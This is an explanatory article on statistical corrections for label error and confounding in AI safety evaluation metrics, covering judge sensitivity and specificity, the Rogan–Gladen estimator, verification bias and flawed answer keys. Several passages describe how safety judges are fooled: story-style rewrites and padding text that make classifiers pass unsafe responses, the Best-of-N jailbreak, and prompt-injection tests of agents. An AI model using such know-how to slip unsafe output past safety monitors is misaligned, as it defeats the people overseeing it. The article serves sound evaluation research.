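# Sensitivity analysis for label error and unmeasured confounding in AI evaluation metrics

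## What label error and confounding do to a safety metric

A safety metric is usually a rate: the share of an AI system's responses, or of its conversations with users, that are unsafe. Evaluators tend to publish this rate with an error bar that usually covers only the role of chance in which cases ended up in the sample. Two other errors can be larger. Some of the "safe" and "unsafe" labels may be wrong, and when evaluators compare two systems, something other than the systems may explain the difference. In a sensitivity analysis for label error and unmeasured confounding, the analyst assigns values to these two unknown errors and recomputes the result. Most of the methods come from epidemiology, where they are called quantitative bias analysis. Econometricians developed a related approach, partial identification.

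Evaluators collect cases, which may be test prompts that the system then answers or a sample of logged conversations that already contain its responses. A judge labels each response as safe or unsafe. The judge can be a human rater, a classifier, a fixed rule or an answer key, but it is often a second language model with written instructions on what counts as unsafe. The observed rate, p, is the number of cases flagged as unsafe divided by the total number of cases. Evaluators want to know the true rate, θ, which is the share of cases that really are unsafe. As in medical screening, a flagged case is called a "positive", so "positive" here means unsafe.

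### Two assistants and a judge

The following data are invented. A company runs two assistants, A and B, and users choose which one to talk to. Evaluators sample 1,000 conversations from the deployment logs of each. The judge flags 120 of A's conversations and 70 of B's, which gives observed rates of 12.0 and 7.0 percent and a ratio of 1.71. The evaluators also have a calibration set of 200 cases, each labeled by both the judge and a human. They treat the human label as the truth.

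| | Human label: unsafe | Human label: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 42 | 9 | 51 |
| Judge passes | 8 | 141 | 149 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

A quarter of these cases are unsafe, but this doesn't indicate the rate in the logs, because the evaluators picked the cases to have enough of each kind. They want to know A's true rate and whether A is really less safe than B.

The standard 95 percent interval for a proportion, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), runs from 10.0 to 14.0 percent for A and from 5.4 to 8.6 percent for B. The matching interval for the ratio of A's rate to B's is 1.29 to 2.27. This is well above 1, so most readers would conclude that A is less safe than B.

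But that formula uses only p and the sample size n. The interval describes how far the observed rate would move if the evaluators drew another 1,000 conversations from the same log and ran the same judge over them. A judge that wrongly flags every conversation about kitchen knives will do it again in the new sample. With 100,000 conversations, A's interval would shrink to about 11.8 to 12.2 percent, but it would still be centered on a wrong number. A larger sample reduces sampling error but not systematic error, a term that Greenland (2014), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Bias Analysis*, uses for the gap between what a statistical model estimates and the real target of the study. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that the existing frameworks for putting error bars on benchmarks assume the judge's labels are true.

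### Wrong labels

Two numbers describe how often a judge errs. Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that it flags a truly unsafe conversation, and specificity (Sp) is the probability that it passes a truly safe one. In the calibration set, the judge flagged 42 of 50 unsafe conversations (Se = 0.84) and passed 141 of 150 safe ones (Sp = 0.94), so it missed 16% of the unsafe conversations and falsely flagged 6% of the safe ones. Youden's J is Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.78 here and would be zero for a judge that labeled by coin toss.

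Safe conversations usually far outnumber unsafe ones, so even a 6 percent false alarm rate can produce many false flags. Suppose the true rate is 5 percent, so that a sample of 1,000 holds 50 unsafe conversations and 950 safe ones. On average, the judge flags 42 of the unsafe conversations and 57 of the safe ones. The observed rate is then 9.9 percent, nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the flags are false. Lee and colleagues show that the observed rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. With this judge, the bias changes direction at a true rate of about 27 percent.

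The same arithmetic explains why analysts prefer to describe a judge by its sensitivity and specificity rather than by the share of its flags that are right (its precision, or positive predictive value). In the calibration set, 42 of 51 flags are right, or 82 percent. At a true rate of 5 percent, only 42 percent of the flags from a judge with the same error rates are right. Brown, Hunnicutt and colleagues (2024), in *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology*, choose sensitivity and specificity because predictive values change with how common the condition is, and so may carry over badly from one population to another.

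*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of how stored memories affect the safety of language-model agents, checks its judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, against human annotations on 855 pairs of responses. Each pair has one response produced with the agent's memory and one without. The judge caught between 95 and 100 percent of the unsafe cases, but humans agreed with only 50 to 69 percent of its flags. Among the responses with memory, it flagged 175 of the 177 that humans called unsafe. Its precision there was 0.61, so it must have flagged about 287 responses in total.

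Those counts also imply that the judge's specificity was about 0.95 on responses without memory and about 0.83 on responses with it. Label error is differential when its rates differ between the systems or conditions being compared, and nondifferential when the rates are the same. Here the error was differential and exaggerated the effect of memory, which multiplied the number of unsafe responses by 2.1 according to the human labels and by about 2.5 according to the judge's.

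In the invented example, suppose that assistant A often repeats a dangerous request before refusing it, and that the judge mislabels some of these refusals as unsafe. The judge's specificity might then be 0.94 on A's conversations and 0.98 on B's. If both assistants had a true rate of 6 percent and the judge's sensitivity were 0.84 for each, the observed rates would be 10.7 percent for A and 6.9 percent for B. Most of the reported gap would then come from the judge's errors.

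Hiding the system's name from the judge does not prevent errors that differ between systems, because the judge still sees each system's output. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) cite figures for three automatic judges of web agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in a browser. The judges recognised 84 to 88 percent of successful runs in the shortest third of runs, but 18 to 48 percent in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues caution that length alone may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, an agent whose runs tend to be long would look less successful than it is.

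A correction also doesn't help if it uses the same pair of error rates for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge marking answers to biology questions had a Youden's J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09, barely better than chance, on another's. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates could produce a seemingly confident finding that the better model is worse. The calibration set for A and B yields only one pair of error rates, so the answer to the evaluators' second question could be wrong in this way.

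### Users who choose for themselves

Even perfect labels would not show whether A is less safe than B, because the comparison may be confounded. An unmeasured confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences both which system handles a case and the outcome. Users picked their own assistant, so the two logs may contain different kinds of conversations.

Confounding alone could produce the observed rates of 12 percent for A and 7 percent for B, even if every label were correct and the assistants were equally safe. Suppose that A has a reputation for answering anything and so attracts more users with risky requests. Such requests make up 30 percent of A's conversations and 10 percent of B's. Suppose also that each assistant gives an unsafe response in 29.5 percent of conversations with a risky request and in 4.5 percent of the rest. A's rate is then 0.30 × 29.5 + 0.70 × 4.5 = 12 percent, and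 B's is 0.10 × 29.5 + 0.90 × 4.5 = 7 percent.

Confounding affects the comparison between the two assistants, but not A's own rate. If 12 percent of A's conversations are unsafe, that remains true even if A's users differ from the other assistant's. Evaluators can avoid confounding by assigning users to assistants at random or by running both assistants on the same prompts, but they rarely have either option when working from existing logs.

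The judge's specificity, the share of risky requests in each log and the effect of such requests are bias parameters. They determine the size of a systematic error, and the main data cannot supply their values. The 2,000 logged conversations show what the judge flagged or passed, but not the truth about each case or what the user wanted. Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, note that values have to come from elsewhere, such as validation studies, earlier research or expert judgement, though the main data can sometimes rule values out. For example, if specificity on B's conversations were much below 0.93, false alarms alone should have produced more than the 70 flags observed in B's log.

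### Where the methods come from

The biostatistician Irwin Bross showed in 1954 that misclassified yes-or-no data can badly distort estimates based on proportions. Methods for dealing with confounding come mostly from the dispute over tobacco. In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues answered the suggestion that some other factor, such as a genetic one, led people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. As Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) retell the argument in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, if smokers have nine times non-smokers' risk of lung cancer and smoking itself has no effect, the hidden factor must be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found such a factor. The E-value, a widely used measure of how strong a confounder would need to be to explain away an association, comes from this reasoning.

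Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment that Lee and colleagues now apply to language-model judges. By 2014 the methods were old enough for Lash, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis*, to turn from how to do the calculations to how to do them well. But Gerlach-Wood and colleagues cite a review of 565 medical studies in which fewer than half mentioned measurement error, and only 7 percent of those went on to investigate or correct it.

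### Four ways to run the analysis

All the methods recompute a result under stated assumptions about the bias parameters. They differ in how much the analyst has to commit to.

The simplest version uses one value for each parameter and gives a single corrected figure. With a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.94, A's corrected rate is 7.7 percent instead of 12.0. Anyone can check the calculation by hand, and it is a good way to find out whether a bias is large enough to worry about. It is weak as a final answer because it treats the sensitivity and specificity as known, although they are estimates from 50 and 150 cases, respectively.

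An analyst who is unsure of the values can try several and tabulate every combination, which Lash and colleagues call multidimensional analysis. The output is a grid of corrected results:

| A's corrected rate | Sp = 0.93 | Sp = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Se = 0.80 | 6.8% | 9.3% |
| Se = 0.88 | 6.2% | 8.4% |

In this small grid, changing specificity by two points moves A's rate more than changing sensitivity by eight points. When little is known about plausible values, the analyst can instead look for the combinations that would overturn the conclusion, which is called a tipping-point analysis. Greenland criticizes grids because they don't show which cells are more believable, and because the choice of range is arbitrary and can include absurd values or leave out real possibilities.

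To compute bounds, the analyst needs only limits on the judge's accuracy, for instance that sensitivity is at least 0.80 and specificity at least 0.93. The result is an interval, called the identified set, that contains every true rate compatible with the data and those limits. For A, it runs from 5.4 to 15.0 percent, before any allowance for sampling error. At the upper end, the judge raises no false alarms and catches only 80 percent of unsafe conversations, so the 12 percent it flagged implies a true rate of 15 percent. At the lower end, it catches every unsafe conversation and wrongly flags 7 percent of the safe ones, the most that the specificity limit permits.

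The limits have to come from outside the logs. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that without outside calibration, the identified set is the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. For example, a judge that flagged 12 percent of conversations at random would produce the same 120 flags whatever the true rate. Adding more judges does not by itself change this, since language models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Bounds are hard to dispute because they rest on few assumptions, but for the same reason they are often wide, and no value inside them counts as more likely than any other.

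The most demanding option is to give each bias parameter a probability distribution. A computer draws a value for each parameter, corrects the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The corrected results form a distribution, usually summarised by its median and a 95 percent interval, and the draws can include sampling error. This method becomes hard to avoid when there are several biases. Comparing A with B takes seven parameters: two sensitivities, two specificities, the share of risky requests in each log, and the effect of such requests. Trying five values for each would make a grid of 78,125 cells.

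Greenland's worked example shows how much allowing for reporting error can change an estimate. In a study of sudden infant death, mothers reported whether they had taken antibiotics during pregnancy. The odds ratio, which is close to the risk ratio because the outcome is rare, was 1.42, with a conventional interval of 1.11 to 1.83. Greenland then put probability distributions on the accuracy of the mothers' reports and ran 250,000 draws. The median odds ratio was 1.2, and the interval widened to 0.37 to 3.4, which is compatible with a large protective effect, a large harmful effect or no effect.

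Someone has to choose the distributions, and a careless choice can mislead. Lash and colleagues warn against drawing related parameters independently, such as the judge's specificity on two similar systems, because the draws will then include implausible combinations. Critics also object that the distributions are arbitrary. Greenland replies that the conventional interval already depends on such a choice, and a stranger one, because it assumes with complete certainty that there is no bias. For assistant A, the conventional interval of 10.0 to 14.0 percent applies to the true rate only if the judge makes no mistakes, but the judge made 17 mistakes in the 200 calibration cases.

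## Measuring how often the labels are wrong

The evaluators used 200 conversations that a human had also labeled to estimate the sensitivity (0.84) and specificity (0.94) of the judge of assistants A and B. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the quality of the human labels and on how the evaluators chose the conversations. If they draw the sample differently and read the results carelessly, the same judge can appear to have a sensitivity of 0.98.

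### Who supplies the trusted label

The people who supply the trusted label have to apply the metric's definition of "unsafe", and definitions differ. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits judges that score jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Its annotators counted a response as harmful even if it complied only partly and with heavy caveats. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) passes a response that gives general background without endorsing the harmful act. A judge built for one of these definitions would seem to make many mistakes when scored against the other.

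Annotators should also work blind. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a defense for models that take audio input, annotators labeled 500 responses without seeing which model had produced them, whether the defense was on, or how the judge had labeled them. Annotators who see the judge's label may lean towards it, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

A panel of language-model judges is a risky substitute for human labelers because the models often make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which four judges were nearly unanimous and consistently disagreed with the human labels. Shared mistakes are a problem for the method Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates each rater's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. As Chen and colleagues point out, it typically requires that raters err independently once the truth is fixed.

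### Which cases to label

The simplest design is a random sample from the log, but unsafe cases are rare, so the sample will contain few of them. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem for programs that find patients with a given disease in medical records. If 2 percent of patients have the disease, a random sample of 500 contains about ten of them. A program that finds nine of the ten has an estimated sensitivity of 90 percent, with an interval from about 60 percent to nearly 100 percent.

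Evaluators therefore often sample by the judge's verdict. Suppose that humans label 100 of the 120 conversations that the judge flagged in A's log, and 100 of the 880 that it passed:

| | Human label: unsafe | Human label: safe | Labeled | In the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 54 | 46 | 100 | 120 |
| Judge passes | 1 | 99 | 100 | 880 |

The judge flagged 54 of the 55 unsafe conversations in this sample, but the resulting sensitivity of 0.98 is an overestimate. The humans read most of the flagged conversations and only a ninth of the others, so the sample contains far too few of the unsafe conversations that the judge missed. Epidemiologists call this verification bias.

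What the sample does estimate correctly is the predictive values. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are right, is 0.54. The negative predictive value (NPV), the share of passes that are right, is 0.99. To convert them, the evaluators scale each row back up to its size in the log. Of the 120 flagged conversations, about 64.8 are unsafe, and of the 880 passed ones, about 8.8. The sensitivity is then 64.8 / (64.8 + 8.8) = 0.88. With p as the observed rate in the log, the general formulas are:

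Se = PPV · p / [PPV · p + (1 − NPV)(1 − p)]

Sp = NPV · (1 − p) / [NPV · (1 − p) + (1 − PPV) · p]

Converting the table raises specificity from 0.68 to 0.94. In Bhasin and colleagues' example, the conversion lowers sensitivity from 0.942 to 0.620.

The converted sensitivity is fragile, though, because it depends on a single unsafe conversation among the 100 passed ones that the humans checked, and that conversation stands for 8.8 in the log. The estimate would be 0.79 if the humans had found two and 1.00 if they had found none. When misses are rare but the judge passed most of the log, it makes sense to use more than half of the labels on passed cases.

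The conversion isn't necessary for A's own log, because the scaled-up counts already give a true rate of (64.8 + 8.8) / 1,000, or 7.4 percent. Evaluators need sensitivity and specificity when they want to use the same judge on another log, because predictive values change with how common unsafe cases are. They can estimate sensitivity and specificity directly from the original calibration set of 200 only if the judge's verdict didn't affect which conversations were included.

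### How many cases

Each error rate uses only part of the set of 200 conversations. The sensitivity of 0.84 comes from the 50 unsafe conversations and has a 95 percent interval of about 0.71 to 0.92. The specificity of 0.94 comes from the 150 safe ones and has a 95 percent interval of about 0.89 to 0.97.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 calibration cases are enough to make the interval on the true rate narrower than 10 percentage points. The judge has a specificity of 0.7 and the observed rate is 30 percent, so false alarms alone could explain every flag. This makes the example favorable, because the corrected rate is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. With the same judge and an observed rate of 50 percent, their formula gives an interval about 21 points wide.

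The length of the interval also depends on how the labels are divided between safe and unsafe cases. For a fairly accurate judge, Lee and colleagues show that the interval is shortest when the number of safe cases is about (1/p − 1) · √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)] times the number of unsafe ones. For assistant A this is 4.5, so a set of 200 should have had about 164 safe conversations and 36 unsafe ones instead of 150 and 50. More labels are needed to estimate specificity because most of A's conversations are safe, and a small error in the false alarm rate applies to all of them. Since nobody knows the judge's error rates beforehand, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten cases of each kind.

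If the judge is more reliable on some kinds of case than on others, evaluators can also get by with fewer human labels by sampling each kind separately. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows that evaluators need fewer human reviews where the judge predicts the human label well, and that the reduction is greatest when such cases make up most of the evaluation.

### Published error rates

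Published error rates need checking before reuse, starting with the denominator. A false negative rate is the share of unsafe responses that a judge labels safe, and a false positive rate is the share of safe responses that it labels unsafe. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge with two safety experts on 270 responses and reported a false negative rate of 9.6 percent and a false positive rate of 3.7 percent. However, it divided both the 26 misses and the 10 false alarms by all 270 responses. The reported precision of 94.4 percent is enough to recover the remaining counts, which put both rates at about 13 percent. *SARSteer* also divides its misses by the whole sample, but it prints the full table, which gives a sensitivity of 0.98 (183 of 186) and a specificity of 0.86 (271 of 314).

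The error rates are much higher in the benchmark that MLCommons, an industry consortium, published in October 2026. Its evaluator, an ensemble of language models, passed 16.4 percent of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones. Maple and colleagues measured these rates on 859 human-labeled responses to jailbreak prompts. They had used the same responses to choose among candidate evaluators, which tends to make the chosen evaluator's error rates look lower than they are.

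Even so, the measured false alarm rate of 37.9 percent cannot be right for the benchmark itself. At that rate, the evaluator would have flagged at least 37.9 percent of all responses there, but it flagged only 18.65 percent of responses to jailbreak prompts and 11.08 percent of responses to the plain versions. Its actual false alarm rate must have been less than half the measured one, and correcting with the measured rate would give a negative estimate for the share of responses that should have been flagged. The calibration responses came from 15 base prompts and 12 systems, while the benchmark used 264 base prompts and eight systems. Maple and colleagues found that the human labels varied more with the system that produced the response than with the annotator, and they recommend drawing future calibration cases from more systems.

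Scoring rules can mislabel results as badly as language models do. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, examined tests in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that an AI agent will read. One rule counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, such as a database query. But the user's legitimate task often required the same tool. The rule flagged 56 of 258 runs (21.7 percent) as successful attacks. When Shaw checked what the agent had actually done with the tool, only 3 runs (1.2 percent) were. Every real success uses the tool, so the rule caught them all and its sensitivity was 1. Its specificity was 0.79, and because real successes were so rare, 95 percent of its flags (53 of 56) were false.

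### Why adversarial responses are different

Judges can fail on adversarial responses even if they do well on ordinary ones, partly because attacks change how a response is written. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, isolated the effect of style. They took 50 unsafe and 50 safe responses and had a language model rewrite them, for example as stories. Human annotators who labeled the stories from scratch agreed completely with the original labels. The four judges did not hold up as well:

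| Judge | Unsafe passed: original | Unsafe passed: story | Safe flagged: original | Safe flagged: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The largest change was 24 points, or 12 of 50 responses. Its exact size is uncertain, but it is hard to attribute to chance because the judge labeled the same 50 responses in both styles. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original responses, but when Eiras and colleagues added harmless text before and after each response, it labeled all 50 unsafe ones as safe.

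Some attacks also select for the judge's mistakes. The Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a prompt and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless responses, 10,000 independent tries are almost certain to produce at least one false flag. The attack then counts as a success even though the model never gave a harmful answer.

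*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested five attack methods on four open models, screened the responses with one automatic judge, and collected human labels for 6,642 responses that the judge had flagged as harmful. Only 1,437 of them, or 22 percent, were harmful according to the human labels (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). In one comparison, Best-of-N went from the highest success rate of all the attacks to the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that were harmful.

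This design measures precision but not how many unsafe responses the screening judge marked as safe, so the correction removes false alarms without adding missed cases. It also limits the title's claim to the responses that the screening judge flagged. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset of these, but their accuracy over all responses would be higher, because the screening had already removed the obvious refusals, which judges tend to get right.

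### When calibration and test cases differ

A calibration set may contain a different share of unsafe cases from the log and still be useful. What has to carry over is the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Ameur and colleagues derive the error that results when they don't. If Se₀, Sp₀ and J₀ describe the judge on the calibration cases, and Se and Sp describe it on the cases under test, the corrected rate is off by:

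[θ(Se − Se₀) + (1 − θ)(Sp₀ − Sp)] / J₀

Suppose that the judge of assistant A has a specificity of 0.94 on ordinary conversations but 0.90 on jailbreak attempts, and the same sensitivity on both. If 5 percent of the responses to jailbreak attempts are unsafe, a correction that uses the specificity from ordinary conversations gives 9.9 percent, about twice the true rate.

One remedy is to measure the judge's error rate separately for each kind of case, but the number of kinds grows quickly. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided agent runs into 48 groups by length, task type and amount of tool use. Even with 4,800 calibration labels, only about 80 percent of the test runs fell into groups with at least five labeled successes and five labeled failures. The average error was 7.7 percentage points.

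They had more success with an audit in which humans label a random 12 percent of the runs under test and evaluators use those labels to correct the judge's scores. The average error stayed at about 2 points. The audit works even if the judge's behavior has changed, because the human labels come from the same runs that the metric describes. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022) draw the same distinction for medical records in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*. A validation study can use a subset of the patients under study or a separate group, but a separate group must be exchangeable with them. For an AI evaluation, that would mean separate runs with the same systems, attacks and kinds of request. Evaluators who compare systems need audited runs from each, since the judge may err differently on each one.

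### When human raters disagree

Human raters often disagree, but Lee and colleagues assume that they agree or have already settled their differences. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the MLCommons study, nine reviewers labeled the same 40 responses. Their agreement was 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe, but only 0.54 on whether it treated the harmful act as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave real help. A single reviewer labeled the other 819 responses, so it is unknown how many of those labels a second reviewer would have disputed.

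Even modest disagreement can matter. Suppose that a second human relabels the 200 calibration conversations for assistants A and B and disagrees with the first on 12 of them:

| | First rater: unsafe, second: safe | First rater: safe, second: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 5 | 4 |
| Judge passes | 1 | 2 |

The two raters' kappa is 0.84, which most researchers would call excellent. But the judge's specificity is 0.97 if a conversation counts as unsafe when either rater says so, and 0.91 if both must. Sensitivity changes only from 0.82 to 0.84. Specificity differs by about six points between the two rules, and a two-point change was enough to move A's corrected rate by more than two percentage points.

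Raters can discuss the disputed cases, or a third rater can break the tie. This helps when one rater has overlooked something. If the definition is unclear, a majority vote only hides the problem, and it is better to compute the result under both the strict and the lenient reading, since these are different definitions of "unsafe", each with its own true rate. Dropping the disputed cases is the worst option, because they are often hard for the judge too, and its error rates will look too low without them.

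### Wrong answer keys

Many benchmarks have no human rater at the time of the test. A program or a language model compares each answer with a key, and some keys are wrong. A right answer then counts as a failure. If failures are the "positives", a wrong key has the same effect as a judge's false alarm, and it matters most when real failures are rare. Suppose that 2 percent of the keys are wrong and that no model's answer ever matches a wrong key:

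| True failure rate | Observed failure rate | Share of observed failures that were right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.6% | 7% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 95% |

Errors in the answer key hardly affect the weakest model's measured failure rate. But when a model's true failure rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, its measured rate falls only from 3.0 to 2.1 percent. A perfect model would score 98 percent, because 2 percent of the answers in the key are wrong. A model that scores higher must be reproducing some of those errors, perhaps because the key was in its training data.

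Real benchmarks can be much worse than this. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions from six benchmarks. On three of them, they examined 152 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, and found only four real failures. In the other 148 cases, the question was flawed, the answer key was wrong, or the grader marked a correct answer wrong, for instance because the model had written the same expression in another form. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, the model's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent after the physicists excluded flawed questions, leaving 116 of 202.

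The physicists chose which questions to review on these four benchmarks by looking at GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, so the corrected scores may favor that model. A flawed question that GPT-5.6-Sol happened to "pass" stayed in, even if it counted against the other models. On PHYBench, one of the six benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Sol went from the lowest score of three models to the highest. Better grading may explain most of that change, but the audit can't separate its effect from the effect of how the questions were chosen.

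*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, used the results of several models, rather than just one, to select questions for review. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, audited 612 questions: those on which four leading models disagreed, those that all twelve models missed, and a random sample of those that all twelve solved. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, let 125 objections stand. Removing those questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking unchanged, except that it broke one tie. Few of the keys were plainly wrong; of the 60 objections that stood among the questions on which the leading models disagreed, 39 concerned ambiguity and only four a wrong answer. No clinician had yet checked the objections.

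Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, notes that label errors also spread from old benchmarks to new ones that copy their labels. Land looks for questions on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones, a sign that the answer key may be wrong. Wrong keys can also hide real failures, because evaluators may dismiss a near-perfect model's last few errors as label noise. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up questions from fifteen benchmarks and found that the leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school word problems.

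### Responses that cannot be scored

Some cases get no usable label. The response may be empty, cut off or in a code that the judge can't read, or the judge may decline to give a verdict. Evaluation software often counts these cases as safe because nothing flagged them.

Responses that the judge can't read lower its effective sensitivity. Suppose A's log contains 80 unsafe conversations, and in 16 of them the assistant's answer is in a code that the judge can't read. The judge catches 84 percent of the other 64, or about 54, so its effective sensitivity across all 80 is about 0.67. In general, the effective sensitivity is Se · (1 − u), where u is the share of unsafe cases that the judge can't score. A calibration set that leaves out unreadable responses will still give a sensitivity estimate of 0.84.

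Leaving such cases out of the metric can bias it unless they are as likely to be unsafe as the rest. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that abstains when it is uncertain and has a guaranteed limit on its errors, but the limit covers only the cases it decides. The scoring rule can matter even on an ordinary exam. In *The Metanym Game* (2026), counting only answers with an explicit final statement lowered three models' scores by 1.5 to 3.5 points on 198 questions.

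A test can also fail before the model has a chance to respond. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, 39 of 43 attacks never reached the agent, but the software still counted them as trials. Another model could not use tools, so no attack could make it misuse one. Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable because a low attack success rate would not show that the model resists attacks.

Evaluators can give unscoreable cases their own category and report its size for each system. Humans can then label a random sample of those cases. If 40 of system A's 1,000 conversations have no usable label and nobody reads any of them, A's true rate could lie anywhere within a range of four percentage points, even if the judge labeled the rest correctly.

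## Correcting a single rate for label error

The judge flagged 12.0 percent of assistant A's conversations as unsafe. That rate and the judge's error rates on the calibration set are enough to estimate what share of A's conversations were actually unsafe.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Flags have two sources. Unsafe conversations make up a share θ of the log, and the judge catches a fraction Se of them. Safe conversations make up the other 1 − θ, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of those. The observed rate is the sum:

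p = θ · Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

Gathering the terms in θ turns this into p = (1 − Sp) + θ · J, where J is Youden's J. A perfectly safe assistant would still have an observed rate of 1 − Sp, and every point of true rate adds J points to that floor. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For A, the floor is 6 percent. Subtracting it from 12 leaves 6, and 6 / 0.78 is 7.7 percent. To check the result, suppose that 77 of 1,000 conversations are unsafe and 923 are safe. The judge then flags about 65 of the unsafe ones and 55 of the safe ones, for a total of 120, which matches the 12 percent.

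The result depends heavily on specificity. With sensitivity fixed at 0.84, A's corrected rate is:

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 12.2% |
| 0.96 | 10.0% |
| 0.94 | 7.7% |
| 0.92 | 5.3% |
| 0.90 | 2.7% |
| 0.88 | 0% |
| 0.86 | −2.9% |

The corrected rate depends much less on sensitivity than on specificity, because A's log contains about twelve safe conversations for every unsafe one. In general, if the true rate is θ, a one-point change in specificity moves the corrected rate (1 − θ)/θ times as far as a one-point change in sensitivity, which is 99 times as far when θ is 1 percent.

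### Impossible results

At a specificity of 0.88, false alarms alone would explain all 120 flags. Any lower specificity makes the corrected rate negative, so at least one input must be wrong.

Sometimes the calibration set is too small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether the items that language models recommend exist in a given catalog. On the film catalog MovieLens, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

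More labels don't help if the judge's error rates on the calibration cases differ from those on the cases being scored. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied the correction to 35 accuracy scores, and 30 of the corrected scores were above 100 percent, equivalent to a negative failure rate. For 28 of those 30, even the lower end of the confidence interval was above 100 percent, so chance did not explain them. The error rates came from a full set of cases, but most of the scores were for subsets that were systematically easier.

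Analysts usually replace a negative corrected rate with zero. This is reasonable if the estimate is slightly below zero and its interval extends well above zero. If the whole interval is negative, the error rates don't fit the data, and reporting zero would make the system look extremely safe.

### The interval around the corrected rate

The corrected rate inherits the uncertainty of p, Se and Sp. The delta method approximates its variance by multiplying each input's variance by the square of the slope, which is how fast θ moves when that input changes. The slopes are 1/J for the observed rate, (1 − θ)/J for specificity and −θ/J for sensitivity. With n judged conversations, m₀ safe calibration cases and m₁ unsafe ones, the variance is:

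Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

For A, the three terms inside the square brackets are:

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of 1,000 conversations | 0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000 | 0.000106 | 23.9% |
| Specificity, from 150 safe cases | 0.923² × 0.94 × 0.06 / 150 | 0.000320 | 72.5% |
| Sensitivity, from 50 unsafe cases | 0.077² × 0.84 × 0.16 / 50 | 0.000016 | 3.6% |

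They add up to 0.000442. Dividing by J², which is 0.608, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. The 95 percent interval is 7.7 ± 5.3, or 2.4 to 13.0 percent. The uncorrected interval was 10.0 to 14.0 percent, so the correction makes the interval more than two and a half times as wide.

Having the judge label more conversations would barely help. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes, for the same formula, that a larger judged sample shrinks only the first term. Judging 10,000 conversations instead of 1,000 would reduce A's margin from 5.3 to 4.7 points. Keeping the 1,000 conversations but using 800 calibration cases instead of 200 would reduce it to 3.5 points.

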